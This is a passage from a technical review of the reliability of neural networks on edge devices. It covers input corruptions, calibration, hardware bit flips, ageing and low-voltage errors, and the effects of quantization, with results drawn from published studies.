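Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a linear model with a 1% error rate in noise of σ = 0.1, for which the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original picture. For the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset, which contain 3,072 numbers each, a typical version with this noise is 5.54 away from the original. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change less than a twentieth as large as noise that is harmless 99% of the time. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error in real networks, and found that most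 pictures were close to the linear prediction. They concluded that the errors attackers find are what one should expect from a model that makes any errors in noise.

Training a classifier on noisy pictures can also give it some protection against attacks, but training against either noise or attacks can make it less accurate on other changes to the image. Noise training raised an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on the Gaussian noise of ImageNet-C from 40.3% to 67.5%, but its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at low contrast. On CIFAR-10, training against attacks lowered accuracy at the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. A product team that tested only noise or attacks would miss these losses.

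The difference seems to come from the scale of the disturbance. Noise changes from one pixel to the next, while fog and low contrast alter broad areas. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises earlier experiments in which networks trained against attacks were sensitive to broad, slowly varying disturbances, while ordinary networks were sensitive to all other disturbances. A network can learn to ignore fine detail, but broad patterns carry most of the content of natural pictures. Training on broad disturbances does not necessarily help either. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), a network trained on noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as simulated fog became less accurate in that fog.

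### Reliance on texture and other fine detail

A network that depends on fine detail will fail when noise, blur or compression damages that detail, even if the object's outline stays clear. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared how people and networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the network ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time.

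Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training pictures in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the standard version. A version trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures had a lower mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C than the standard version, 69.3 compared with 76.7. This suggested that relying on shape makes a network robust.

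In a later experiment, the variety of the training pictures mattered more than the preference for shape. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues trained small networks to recognise 20 types of object. One network learned partly from edge drawings, which contain shape but no texture. Its preference for shape was even stronger than that of the network trained on repainted pictures, but its average accuracy on corrupted pictures was only 62.0%, against 64.7% for ordinary training and 77.6% for repainted pictures. The best network, at 79.0%, learned from ordinary pictures blended with repainted edge drawings and had only a modest preference for shape.

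The texture finding is now disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the mixed pictures used in 2018 had texture across the background as well as the object, which favoured texture. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and models kept.

| | Texture smoothed away | Picture cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled | Colour removed |
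|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 (5 million parameters) | 76% | 22% | 86% |
| CLIP (87 million parameters) | 95% | 76% | 98% |

Shuffling small pieces reduced accuracy the most, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may account for part of the loss. Either way, these networks depend on small details that blur and compression can easily destroy. Modern training removes much of this weakness, but MobileNetV3, which is designed for phones, lost the largest share of its accuracy of all twelve models in every test.

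The most important visual feature also depends on the task. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite images relied more on texture. A colour cast that hardly affects a camera that recognises household objects could therefore cause wrong predictions in one that examines skin.

### Stored statistics that no longer fit

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network in a steady range. For each feature, meaning a pattern that the network has learned to respond to, the layer computes

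ẑ = (z − μ) / s

where z is the strength of the response, μ its average and s its standard deviation. The network usually takes μ and s from the training pictures and keeps them fixed during inference.

Suppose a feature responds to the edges of digits, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in clear weather. A strong edge with a response of 14 is normalized to (14 − 10)/2 = 2. If fog halves every response, the same edge gives 7, which is normalized to (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5. The later layers then receive a value that, in clear weather, meant an unusually weak edge. But the average response in fog is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, and normalizing with these figures gives (7 − 5)/1 = 2, as before.

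In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues replaced the stored batch-normalization statistics with ones computed from the corrupted pictures, without changing any learned weights. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The correction improved all 25 networks in a standard software library, typically lowering mean corruption error (mCE) by about 10 points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports significant gains from the same correction. Some test-time adaptation methods are also based on it.

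The correction works only if the disturbance is consistent. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, it lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because no single average fits fog, noise and blur at once. Stored statistics are also only part of the problem. Versions of ResNet-50 without batch normalisation had an mCE of about 72, better than the standard version's 76.7 but much worse than the 62.2 the standard version reached with corrected statistics. Those networks probably have the same mismatch, but spread through their weights, where it is harder to correct.

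### Errors that grow or fade between layers

A deep network passes each change in its input through many layers. If layer i can enlarge a change by a factor of at most Fᵢ, then L layers can enlarge it by at most

F₁ × F₂ × … × F_L

If each of five layers can triple a change, together they could enlarge it 243 times. *Energy-Efficient Stochastic Computing (SC) Neural Networks for Internet of Things Devices* (2025) multiplied the layers' factors for a six-layer network and found that noise entering at the first layer could grow hundreds of times in the worst case.

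Random noise rarely comes near this limit. Suppose a layer enlarges one direction out of 100 by a factor of 10 and halves all the others. A signal along the enlarged direction grows tenfold. Random noise of size 1 spreads over all 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each, and comes out with a size of √(1² + 99 × 0.05²), or about 1.1. The ratio of signal to noise therefore rises about ninefold. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) gives this explanation for why random noise added at one layer of a trained network has little effect on the layers above it.

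An attacker can change the input in the favoured direction. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) found that when ordinary noise-removal software cleaned an attacked picture, the small part of the attacker's change that remained grew from layer to layer until the network gave a wrong answer.

Noise that enters a network early still tends to do more harm than noise that enters late. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) added noise to one layer at a time in small networks, and accuracy fell most when the noise entered the first hidden layer. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes the same pattern in a network for CIFAR-10. These results don't fully fit with the fading of random noise, and the size of the noise and the design of the network may explain the difference. Design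 clearly matters in vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process each one as a list of numbers. *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026) added noise throughout such a network and found that the patches accumulated much more noise from earlier layers than the separate list that summarises the whole picture.

For a camera, this suggests that photon noise should fade more than fog or blur of the same size. Fog and blur change the edges and surfaces that the network's favoured directions respond to, so the layers are likely to pass the change on with the signal.

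### Why confidence can stay high

A classifier usually converts its scores into a probability for each answer. With two classes, its confidence in the chosen answer is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The formula calculates confidence from the margin alone, so a model with a margin of 3 is 95% confident whichever side of the boundary the input is on.

Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly, each with a margin of 3. A disturbance then pushes 40 of them across the decision boundary, to a margin of 3 on the wrong side. Accuracy drops from 100% to 60%, but the model is still 95% confident in every answer. Random noise tends to leave many inputs near the boundary, where confidence is low. Systematic changes are more dangerous because they can carry inputs far past the boundary, where the model is confident but wrong.

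Confidence calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers usually measure it by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) · |accuracy of group g − average confidence of group g|

where n_g is the number of predictions in group g and n the total. In the example, the ECE rises from 5 to 35 percentage points.

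Calibration gets worse along with accuracy in older image models, but not necessarily in newer ones. Researchers expected this decline in calibration for years, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues for it, as later work often does. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and newer models on ImageNet-C and found that the older ones became markedly overconfident as the corruption increased. The newer ones tended to be underconfident on ordinary pictures, so the drop in accuracy brought them closer to the right level of confidence or made them only slightly overconfident.

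Recent vision-language models are also fairly well calibrated on altered images. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) on four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artworks, of 3.92 points for a model without extra training and 2.03 points with the paper's method. However, none of the four sets consists of images with fog, noise or sensor faults.

Correcting a language model's confidence can improve calibration on familiar questions but worsen it on others. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a correction that gave good calibration on the kind of data used to fit it, but worse calibration than the model's uncorrected probabilities in a different area of mathematics. *CALIBER* (2026) improved calibration on two unfamiliar sets of questions but still found gaps between confidence and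 accuracy.

Good calibration would help a device determine when to request help or slow down, but it does not make the predictions correct. A model that is 50% confident and right half the time has an expected calibration error of zero. Most evidence on current models comes from large ones, so a developer cannot assume that a small network on a camera chip behaves the same way.

### Too little variety or lost information

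A disturbance can cause errors for two reasons. The input may still contain enough information for the right answer, but in a form the model has not learned to use. Or the information may have been lost before the input reached the model.

Mummadi and colleagues provide a clear case of the first kind. Their ordinary network was right about 87% of the time on clean pictures but only 43% on blurred ones. They then retrained only the scaling and offset values in its normalisation layers on blurred pictures, leaving the filters that detect patterns unchanged, and accuracy rose to 77%. The blurred pictures must therefore have contained most of the necessary information, and the network must already have been extracting it but giving it too little weight.

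JPEG compression can cause wrong predictions even when people can hardly see its effect. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy pictures. It was 57% accurate on pictures with the strongest Gaussian noise, but 10% accurate on compressed versions of such pictures. It recognised a noisy picture of a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but classified the compressed version as a submarine.

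More varied training data can prevent many errors like these. Schneider and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, one trained only on ImageNet and the other pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The mCE was 66.6 for the first and 51.7 for the second. Correcting the normalisation statistics improved the first by 9.9 points but the second by only 0.1, so pretraining on the larger collection had apparently already made the second network robust to the mismatch.

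Saturation is the simplest case of lost information. If a "30" sign and an "80" sign both reflect so much sunlight that every pixel reaches its maximum, the two pictures are identical. A model gives the same answer to identical inputs, so it must be wrong about at least one of the signs. The most that training can do is teach the model to guess the sign that is more common on such roads.

Noise can set a similar limit without making the pictures identical. Suppose the two signs are equally likely and their noise-free pictures are a distance D apart. With independent normal noise of size σ, even the best possible classifier has an error rate of

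Φ(−D / (2σ))

With D = 1 and σ = 0.1, the lowest possible error rate is less than one in a million. Fog with 100 metres of visibility cuts the contrast of a sign 50 metres away to about 22% of its original value, so D falls to 0.22. If the noise stays the same, the lowest possible error rate rises to 13.6%. Amplifying the picture does not help, because it increases D and σ by the same factor. To get below this rate, the device has to collect more information, for example by combining several frames, moving closer or using another sensor.

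The two causes often occur together, and retraining doesn't always distinguish them. If accuracy recovers after training on the disturbance, the information was still in the input, but if it doesn't, the information may be gone or the training may have been inadequate. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with strong noise, and it reached 77.5% accuracy on new pictures with the same noise, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean ones. Some of that gap may be information lost to the noise. But the network scored 99.9% on its noisy training pictures, so it had largely memorised them, and more data might have narrowed the gap.

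## Faults in the processor and memory

A hardware fault can make a correct model produce a wrong output from a clean input. The chip stores the model's weights as bits in memory and uses them in millions or billions of multiplications and additions per prediction. One wrong bit or late signal can change the result, and the program usually still returns an answer.

### Kinds of fault and their causes

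Hardware faults can be transient, intermittent or permanent. A transient fault disappears when the device restarts or rewrites the affected memory. An intermittent fault often depends on temperature or workload, which makes it hard to reproduce. A permanent fault is lasting damage, and the usual remedy is to replace the part.

The best-known transient fault is the soft error, in which a particle flips a bit without damaging the hardware. The particle may come from cosmic rays or radioactive traces in the chip's packaging. It frees electric charge in the silicon, and Shafique and colleagues explain that the bit is likely to flip if this charge exceeds a threshold. In very small circuits, one particle can flip several bits at once. *Safe-NEureka*, by Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), describes how shrinking a circuit makes each memory cell a smaller target but also reduces the charge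 needed to flip it. Modern chips have so many more cells that the error rate of the whole chip tends to rise.

Most other causes affect timing. A processor's clock allows a fixed time for each step, and if a signal arrives late, the chip records the wrong bit. A low supply voltage slows signals and makes memory cells easier to flip. Manufacturing variation makes some transistors slower than others on the same chip. Over the years, electric fields create defects that make transistors switch more slowly. Heat accelerates this ageing and also forces some devices to slow down. Timing errors are often intermittent at first, because only the slowest signals arrive late. Intermittent faults that recur can eventually become permanent.

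### Two bit flips

The damage from a flip depends on which bit it hits. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Apart from a few special cases, its size is

(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

A 32-bit floating-point number stores 0.5 with a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last fraction bit changes 0.5 by about 0.00000006.

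An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, and its first bit counts for −128. Flipping that bit turns a weight of 5 (00000101) into −123 (10000101), a change of 128, or half the range. Flipping the last bit turns it into 4. Storing weights as integers therefore limits the damage from any one flip. However, a larger share of the bits matter in an integer than in a 32-bit floating-point number, where flipping any one of the 23 fraction bits changes the value by at most half.

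Many bit flips have no effect on the output. The chip may overwrite the bit before using it, or the damaged weight may multiply an input of zero. Many networks also replace negative values with zero between layers, which erases some errors. An error that reaches the final scores changes the answer only if it changes which score is highest. A few flips ruin the output by creating a value so large that it outweighs every other term in a sum. Flips in the circuits that control the calculation can also do serious damage. When Tedeschi and colleagues simulated flips in an unprotected controller, the chip rarely froze but more often skipped part of the calculation and returned a wrong result.

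### Simulated bit flips

Researchers often study these errors by fault injection, in which software flips bits in a simulated chip or a running model. They can also place a real chip in a particle beam. This gives a realistic failure rate, but *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) points out that it may not reveal enough about which parts of the chip to protect.

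In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) injected faults into five image classifiers that used 16-bit integers. They tested the classifiers on 512 ImageNet pictures and gave each number in the affected data a 10% chance of one flipped bit. The table shows the accuracy of three of the classifiers and the average for all five.

| Flipped bit | AlexNet | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | Average of five |
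|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 85.2% | 84.4% | 80.4% |
| One of the lowest four | 77.2% | 85.1% | 84.3% | 80.4% |
| One of the five below the sign bit | 40.6% | 67.8% | 72.8% | 54.7% |
| Sign bit | 5.9% | 57.9% | 74.7% | 46.4% |
| Any bit | 13.5% | 64.0% | 70.3% | 47.5% |

The effect of a fault also depends on which layer it is in. Faults in 1% of the numbers in ResNet18's first layer reduced accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points, compared with 16 for the next most sensitive layer. In VGG16, the last layer was the most sensitive.

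Some edge devices split a network between two or more accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips specialised for neural networks. Software usually chooses the split that minimises delay and energy use. RAPID-DNN adds the expected loss of accuracy from faults as a third goal and tests the most sensitive layers more often when comparing splits. With a random bit flipped in 10% of the numbers, this raised average accuracy from 47.5% to 57.3% and increased delay by 2.4% and energy use by 3.3%. With 1% of the numbers affected, accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 1.3 points.

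Debnath and colleagues call the 10% rate a stress test, and it is far above what particles alone would cause. At the rate Tedeschi and colleagues cite for low Earth orbit, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day, corrupting a tenth of the 16-bit numbers in memory would take about 34,000 years. Debnath and colleagues also give no separate fault rates for their two accelerators, so it is unclear how much a real product would gain from moving a layer from one to the other.

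### Simulated low voltage in robots

Low voltage can cause far more errors than particles do, but manufacturers have a strong reason to use it. A chip's power consumption is roughly proportional to the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.75 volts saves about 31% of the power.

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) simulated the resulting timing errors in JARVIS-1, an AI agent that carries out tasks in the video game Minecraft. Its planner, a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, plans the subtasks, and its controller, with 61 million parameters, chooses each action. The planner's success rate fell sharply when about 2 in 100 million bits were wrong. The controller tolerated errors until about 1 in 10,000 bits were wrong, a rate 5,000 times as high.

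The planner is more vulnerable to errors than the controller, partly because the controller chooses a new action at every step and can make up for a bad one, while a bad plan can misdirect the agent for hundreds of steps. The planner also has a few internal values that are much larger than the rest. Its layers rescale all their values using summary statistics such as the average, and a single large error can distort these statistics. In one example, an error raised the average from 5.36 to 9.93, which changed every value in the layer.

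CREATE combines three countermeasures. The chip sets any result outside the normal range to zero. Developers transform the planner's weights in advance to spread its largest values over many numbers without changing its answers. The chip lowers the controller's voltage further during steps where a mistake matters little, such as wandering in search of a tree, and raises it for precise steps, such as chopping the tree down.

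At 0.75 volts, the unprotected agent almost never completed its tasks. Zeroing extreme results restored an average of 71% of the error-free success rate, and transforming the planner's weights as well raised this to 97%. With all three countermeasures, the agent used 40.6% less energy for computing than at the normal voltage and succeeded just as often. The same methods saved energy in four other robot models on standard benchmarks. All these results come from simulated errors, and the study did not test a physical robot.

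### Simulated ageing

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026) use a simple approximation for the delay of a transistor:

delay ∝ 1 / (V − V_th)

A transistor switches on at its threshold voltage, which ageing raises by about 50 millivolts over ten years. If the threshold starts at 0.3 volts and rises by 25 millivolts, the circuit's delay grows by about 5% at a supply of 0.8 volts, but by 9% at 0.6 volts. A chip that has aged while running at high voltage can therefore start making errors soon after it switches to a lower voltage to save power.

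Sarmadi and colleagues simulated a complete circuit for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and set the clock as fast as the circuit could run when new. They rated ageing from 0% for a new chip to 100% for the worst case. At 0.8 volts, accuracy fell by 30% at an ageing level of 30%, and by up to 70% at a level of 35%. At 0.6 volts, it fell by 55% at a level of only 20%. The decline was sudden because errors accumulated from layer to layer.

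Chip designers normally prevent this by running the clock more slowly than a new chip requires. In the simulation at 0.8 volts, lengthening each clock cycle by less than 3%, from 0.185 to 0.190 nanoseconds, kept accuracy stable until almost the end of the chip's life. Ageing is therefore mainly a danger for chips whose designers have cut this safety margin to gain speed or save energy.

### Failure rates and real particle beams

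Engineers express the failure rate of a chip in FIT, or failures in time, which is the number of failures per billion device-hours:

expected failures = FIT × number of devices × hours / 10⁹

A device with a rate of 1,000 FIT fails on average once in a million hours, or about 114 years. Its owner will probably never see a failure. But if a million such devices are running continuously, the manufacturer can expect about one failure an hour.

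Particle beams make such rare events measurable. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and Sentieys, 2022) reports tests of the GAP8, a low-power chip for edge devices, in a neutron beam hundreds of millions of times as intense as the natural flux at sea level. The average result over five programs corresponds to one failure per 66.6 million hours at sea level, or about 15 FIT (failures per billion hours). At that rate, a million of these chips would average one failure every 2.8 days.

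One of the five programs was a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. It had the highest failure rate, about 33 FIT when calculated from its running time and the number of runs between failures. However, 96% of the errors in its output altered the scores without changing the chosen digit.

A fault that stays in memory can affect many predictions in a row. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran the neural network ResNet-20 on a circuit board in a proton beam, repeatedly using the same ten small pictures. The program stopped seven times in about an hour of monitored operation. Restarting the program was enough to recover from some stops, but for one the researchers had to turn off the beam and cycle the power.

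The board twice kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer episode, the network classified 61 pictures correctly and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The answers arrived at the usual speed, the operating system logged no related error, and the memory test and power readings were normal. A monitor that checked only whether the program was running would have missed the problem. The episode might have lasted longer if the researchers' software had not reloaded the accelerator after every 100 pictures.

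All nine failures occurred with a wide beam that covered the main memory as well as the processor. The memory had no error correction, so it is a plausible cause. But the wide-beam runs also came last, after the board had absorbed more radiation, so the experiment cannot establish the cause.

Short tests can miss sudden drops in accuracy. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a spiking neural network, whose units communicate through brief pulses, in a neutron beam. The network's accuracy on handwritten digits stayed at around 82% in runs of about 20 minutes, but dropped abruptly in two of six four-hour runs.

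### Protections and their costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits along with the data. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A single flipped bit makes a unique combination of checks fail, which identifies the bit. The common version corrects one flip in a 64-bit word and detects two, so it can fail when one particle flips several bits in the same word. Some memories correct only the copy that the processor reads and leave the stored error in place. The on-chip memory on Memon and colleagues' board worked this way and kept reporting an error at the same address. Software can prevent errors from accumulating by periodically rewriting the memory with corrected values.

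Error-correcting memory does not protect the arithmetic. If a chip runs a calculation twice and the results differ, there has been an error, but the chip cannot determine which result is right and has to try again. With three results, it can take the majority answer. Shafique and colleagues mention that Tesla's self-driving computer has two chips to tolerate faults.

Safe-NEureka, an accelerator designed for satellites, can switch this protection on and off. In its fast mode, the two halves of its calculating circuit share the work. In its safe mode, both halves do the same work at slightly different times, so that one disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. If the results differ, the chip goes back a short way and recalculates. The chip always runs three copies of its small controller, and error-correcting codes protect the connection to memory. A satellite could use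 the safe mode to avoid collisions and the fast mode to filter out cloudy pictures.

Tedeschi and colleagues simulated 100,000 single faults in each of several tests. Between 6.5% and 7.6% of the faults caused a wrong result in the unprotected design, compared with 0.20% to 0.25% in the safe mode. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the protective circuits themselves.

Clipping adds much less overhead. Developers record the normal range of values inside a network, and the chip then limits any value outside that range or sets it to zero. This usually makes the error much smaller but does not remove it. Clipping cannot detect an error that stays within the normal range, which is why CREATE also uses other countermeasures.

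If a test finds broken calculating units, developers can also remove the network connections that depend on them or retrain the network with the faults present. This suits permanent faults because they stay in the same place, but each chip may have different faults and need its own version of the model. For timing errors, Sarmadi and colleagues trained their network with random noise that imitated the errors of aged circuits. At 0.8 volts and an ageing level of 45%, this improved accuracy by around 52%. Adding noise to the training updates also helped at high ageing levels, but it reduced accuracy on newer chips, and combining the two kinds of noise did not work.

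The costs vary widely:

| Protection | Main use | Typical or reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Flips in stored data | 8 check bits for every 64 data bits |
| Safe-NEureka, fast mode | Faults in the controller and memory connection | 15% more area, 5% lower speed, 11% lower energy efficiency |
| Safe-NEureka, safe mode | Faults throughout the accelerator | The same 15% more area, 48% lower speed, 53% lower energy efficiency |
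| Three full copies | Any fault in one copy | At least three times the area |
| Zeroing extreme results in CREATE | Large calculation errors | 0.08% more area, 0.10% more power |
| Slower clock | Ageing and other timing errors | About 3% lower speed in the digit-reading circuit |
| Training around faults | Known permanent faults or expected noise | Extra training, sometimes for each chip |

### Hardware faults compared with input errors

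Natural particles cause far fewer wrong answers on the ground than poor inputs do. At sea-level radiation, the GAP8's neural network failed about once in 22 billion runs, and at most about 4% of those failures changed the digit, which is less than one wrong digit in 500 billion runs. A model that misreads 1% of its inputs would make 5 billion mistakes in 500 billion runs.

The comparison does not account for faults that persist, because the test reset the chip before each run. But even if every failure made the device give wrong results for a full day, it would be wrong only about 0.00008% of the time. Chips larger than the GAP8, which has little more than half a megabyte of memory, have more circuitry for particles to hit. The comparison of five phones on identical image files also found little disagreement between processors, although it was not designed to catch rare faults.

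Radiation matters much more in space. At the rates that Tedeschi and colleagues cite, a megabyte of unprotected memory would have a bit flip about every 250 days in low Earth orbit and every 27 days in the higher geostationary orbit. During an extreme solar event in geostationary orbit, it could have almost one flip a second.

The studies of ageing and low voltage do not provide comparable error rates for devices in use. Errors from these causes depend on the manufacturer's safety margins and should be rare in a chip with a conservative clock speed and voltage. Without those margins, they can easily outnumber input errors, as they did in the unprotected Minecraft agent at 0.75 volts.

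## Why these errors are harder to control on edge devices

A model in a data centre would also misread a foggy picture or the output of a drifting sensor. But a data centre can run a larger model, cool its chips and replace a faulty version within minutes. An edge device has a fixed amount of memory and a limited power supply, and often nobody checks its answers. Some of these conditions cause new errors, and others let existing errors continue.

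### Memory, energy and quantization

Neural networks often store their weights as 32-bit numbers, which take up four bytes each. At that size, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs 6 gigabytes for its weights alone, more than many phones have free. Reading the weights from memory also uses energy. Developers can choose a network with fewer parameters or use quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. With 4-bit weights, the same model needs about 0.75 gigabytes.

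*Small yet Assistive* (2026) presents a model that gives blind and low-vision people spoken descriptions of what is in front of them. To run it on a Samsung Galaxy A55, its developers shrank the language part from 783 to 251 megabytes. *An Empirical Study of On-Device Translation for Real-Time Live-Stream Chat* (2026) found that the older iPhone 11 Pro did not have enough memory for a model with 1 billion parameters.

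The simplest kind of quantization multiplies each weight by a fixed scale and rounds the result to a whole number. For weights between −1 and 1, the scale is 128 for 8-bit quantization and 8 for 4-bit quantization. The device later divides by the same scale to get an approximate weight.

| Original weight | 8-bit integer | Approximate weight | 4-bit integer | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
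| 0.3 | 38 | 0.297 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 0.203 | 2 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | −64 | −0.5 | −4 | −0.5 |

With 4 bits, the weights 0.3 and 0.2 both round to 0.25. Suppose a classifier answers "30" if 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂ is positive and "80" if it is negative. For the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the score is 0.2 with the original weights and 0.125 with the 4-bit ones, so both give "30". If fog raises x₂ to 1.2, the original score is still positive, at 0.06, but the 4-bit score is −0.05, so the answer changes to "80". The 8-bit score stays close to the original, at 0.053. Rounding is most likely to change the answer when the margin, the score's distance from zero, is already small, and natural disturbances tend to shrink it. Practical methods reduce the rounding error by giving each small group of weights its own scale.

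### Quantized models under covariate shift

In *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared eight network architectures before and after quantization with TensorFlow Lite and CoreML, the standard tools for Android and Apple phones. They tested the networks on ordinary test data and on 42 shifted sets of pictures and text. Besides accuracy, they counted disagreements, which are inputs that the original and quantized models classify differently.

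Covariate shift increased the number of disagreements in 241 of 294 comparisons. The largest increase was in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its 8-bit version disagreed with the original on 14 of 10,000 ordinary pictures and on 542 of 10,000 foggy ones. Quantization also raised the network's accuracy on the foggy pictures by 0.78 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen a slight improvement and missed that more than 5% of the answers had changed.

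The quantized model was more accurate than the original in 86 of 292 cases, and whether quantization raised or lowered accuracy could depend on the disturbance. Quantizing one ResNet-20 to 8 bits raised its accuracy by 0.36 points on ordinary pictures and 1.98 points on pictures with zoom blur, but lowered it by 2.67 points on pictures with Gaussian noise. Disagreements between the original and quantized models were concentrated where the two highest probabilities were close together, as the example with the rounded weights suggests. Of four measures of uncertainty, the gap between those probabilities was the best or joint best predictor of disagreement in 27 of 30 tests.

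Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, can reduce a vision transformer's accuracy more on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) stored the weights of DeiT-Small in 4 bits, which shrank the model from 84 to 26 megabytes. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell only from 79.9% to 78.9%. At the highest severity in ImageNet-C, it fell from 39.5% to 33.8% on low-contrast pictures and from 33.2% to 28.9% on pictures with Gaussian noise. A ResNet-50 in the same study lost just 0.15 percentage points on pictures with impulse noise, but this is weak evidence that ResNet-50 tolerates quantization. The model shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, so the quantization tool had apparently left most of it uncompressed.

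The best evidence that quantization can help comes from *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025), which applied 16 quantization methods to ten models that match pictures with text, such as CLIP. The 8-bit versions that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary pictures were, on average, 8.9% more accurate than the original models on pictures with simulated noise, blur and weather. They were slightly less accurate on natural variations, such as sketches and unusually difficult photographs.

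One proposed explanation is that rounding adds about the same amount of error to strong and weak features. This error drowns out the weak features, which carry much of the fine detail, so the model has to rely on coarse shapes. This makes it less sensitive to noise and blur, which also affect fine detail. But the model may need fine detail to recognise an animal against an unusual background. Simple rounding widened the relative gap in accuracy between animals in expected and unexpected settings by 2.6 points with 8-bit weights and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights.

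This does not explain why DeiT-Small got worse in noise, but several differences between the studies probably do. DeiT-Small had 4-bit weights and no further training, while many of the models in the 2025 study had 8-bit weights and extra training to adjust to the rounding. Bouguerra and colleagues also excluded the models that quantization had damaged most from this comparison. A network with spare capacity can also absorb rounding errors better. In their tests, the accuracy a model lost to quantization correlated strongly (0.91) with the accuracy it lost when they removed weights at random. Small networks for edge devices tend to have less spare capacity, although some small models trained on carefully filtered data tolerated quantization better than larger ones trained on noisy data.

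Clean accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a compressed model. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) compared two ResNet-18 networks with similar accuracy on clean pictures, one of which was prone to severe failure after quantization. Even before quantization, that network tended to do worse on many kinds of altered pictures, so testing on them might give some warning.

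### Vision-language models on phones

Phones can now run small models that answer questions about pictures, and careful quantization preserves most of their average accuracy. *StepX-Edge* (2026), a model that interprets what is on a phone's screen, lost less than 1%. Its developers kept the vision part at higher precision and trained the language part to compensate for the rounding. The quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), some 3-bit versions kept more accuracy than a simpler 4-bit version that used more memory. But *Llama-Mobile* (2026) reports that directly rounding weights to fewer than 3.5 bits each made models significantly worse.

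A model's average score doesn't show how much its answers vary in quality. *Quantized Vision-Language Models for Damage Assessment* (2026) tested three versions of one model on 254 photographs of bridges with exposed reinforcing bars, and scored each description from 0 to 5. The 4-bit version gave 46 descriptions that scored 5 and another 46 that scored 1 or less, and the researchers judged it unsuitable for inspections. The 5-bit version was more consistent and only slightly slower. The 8-bit version was about 3% better than the 5-bit version, a difference that could be due to chance.

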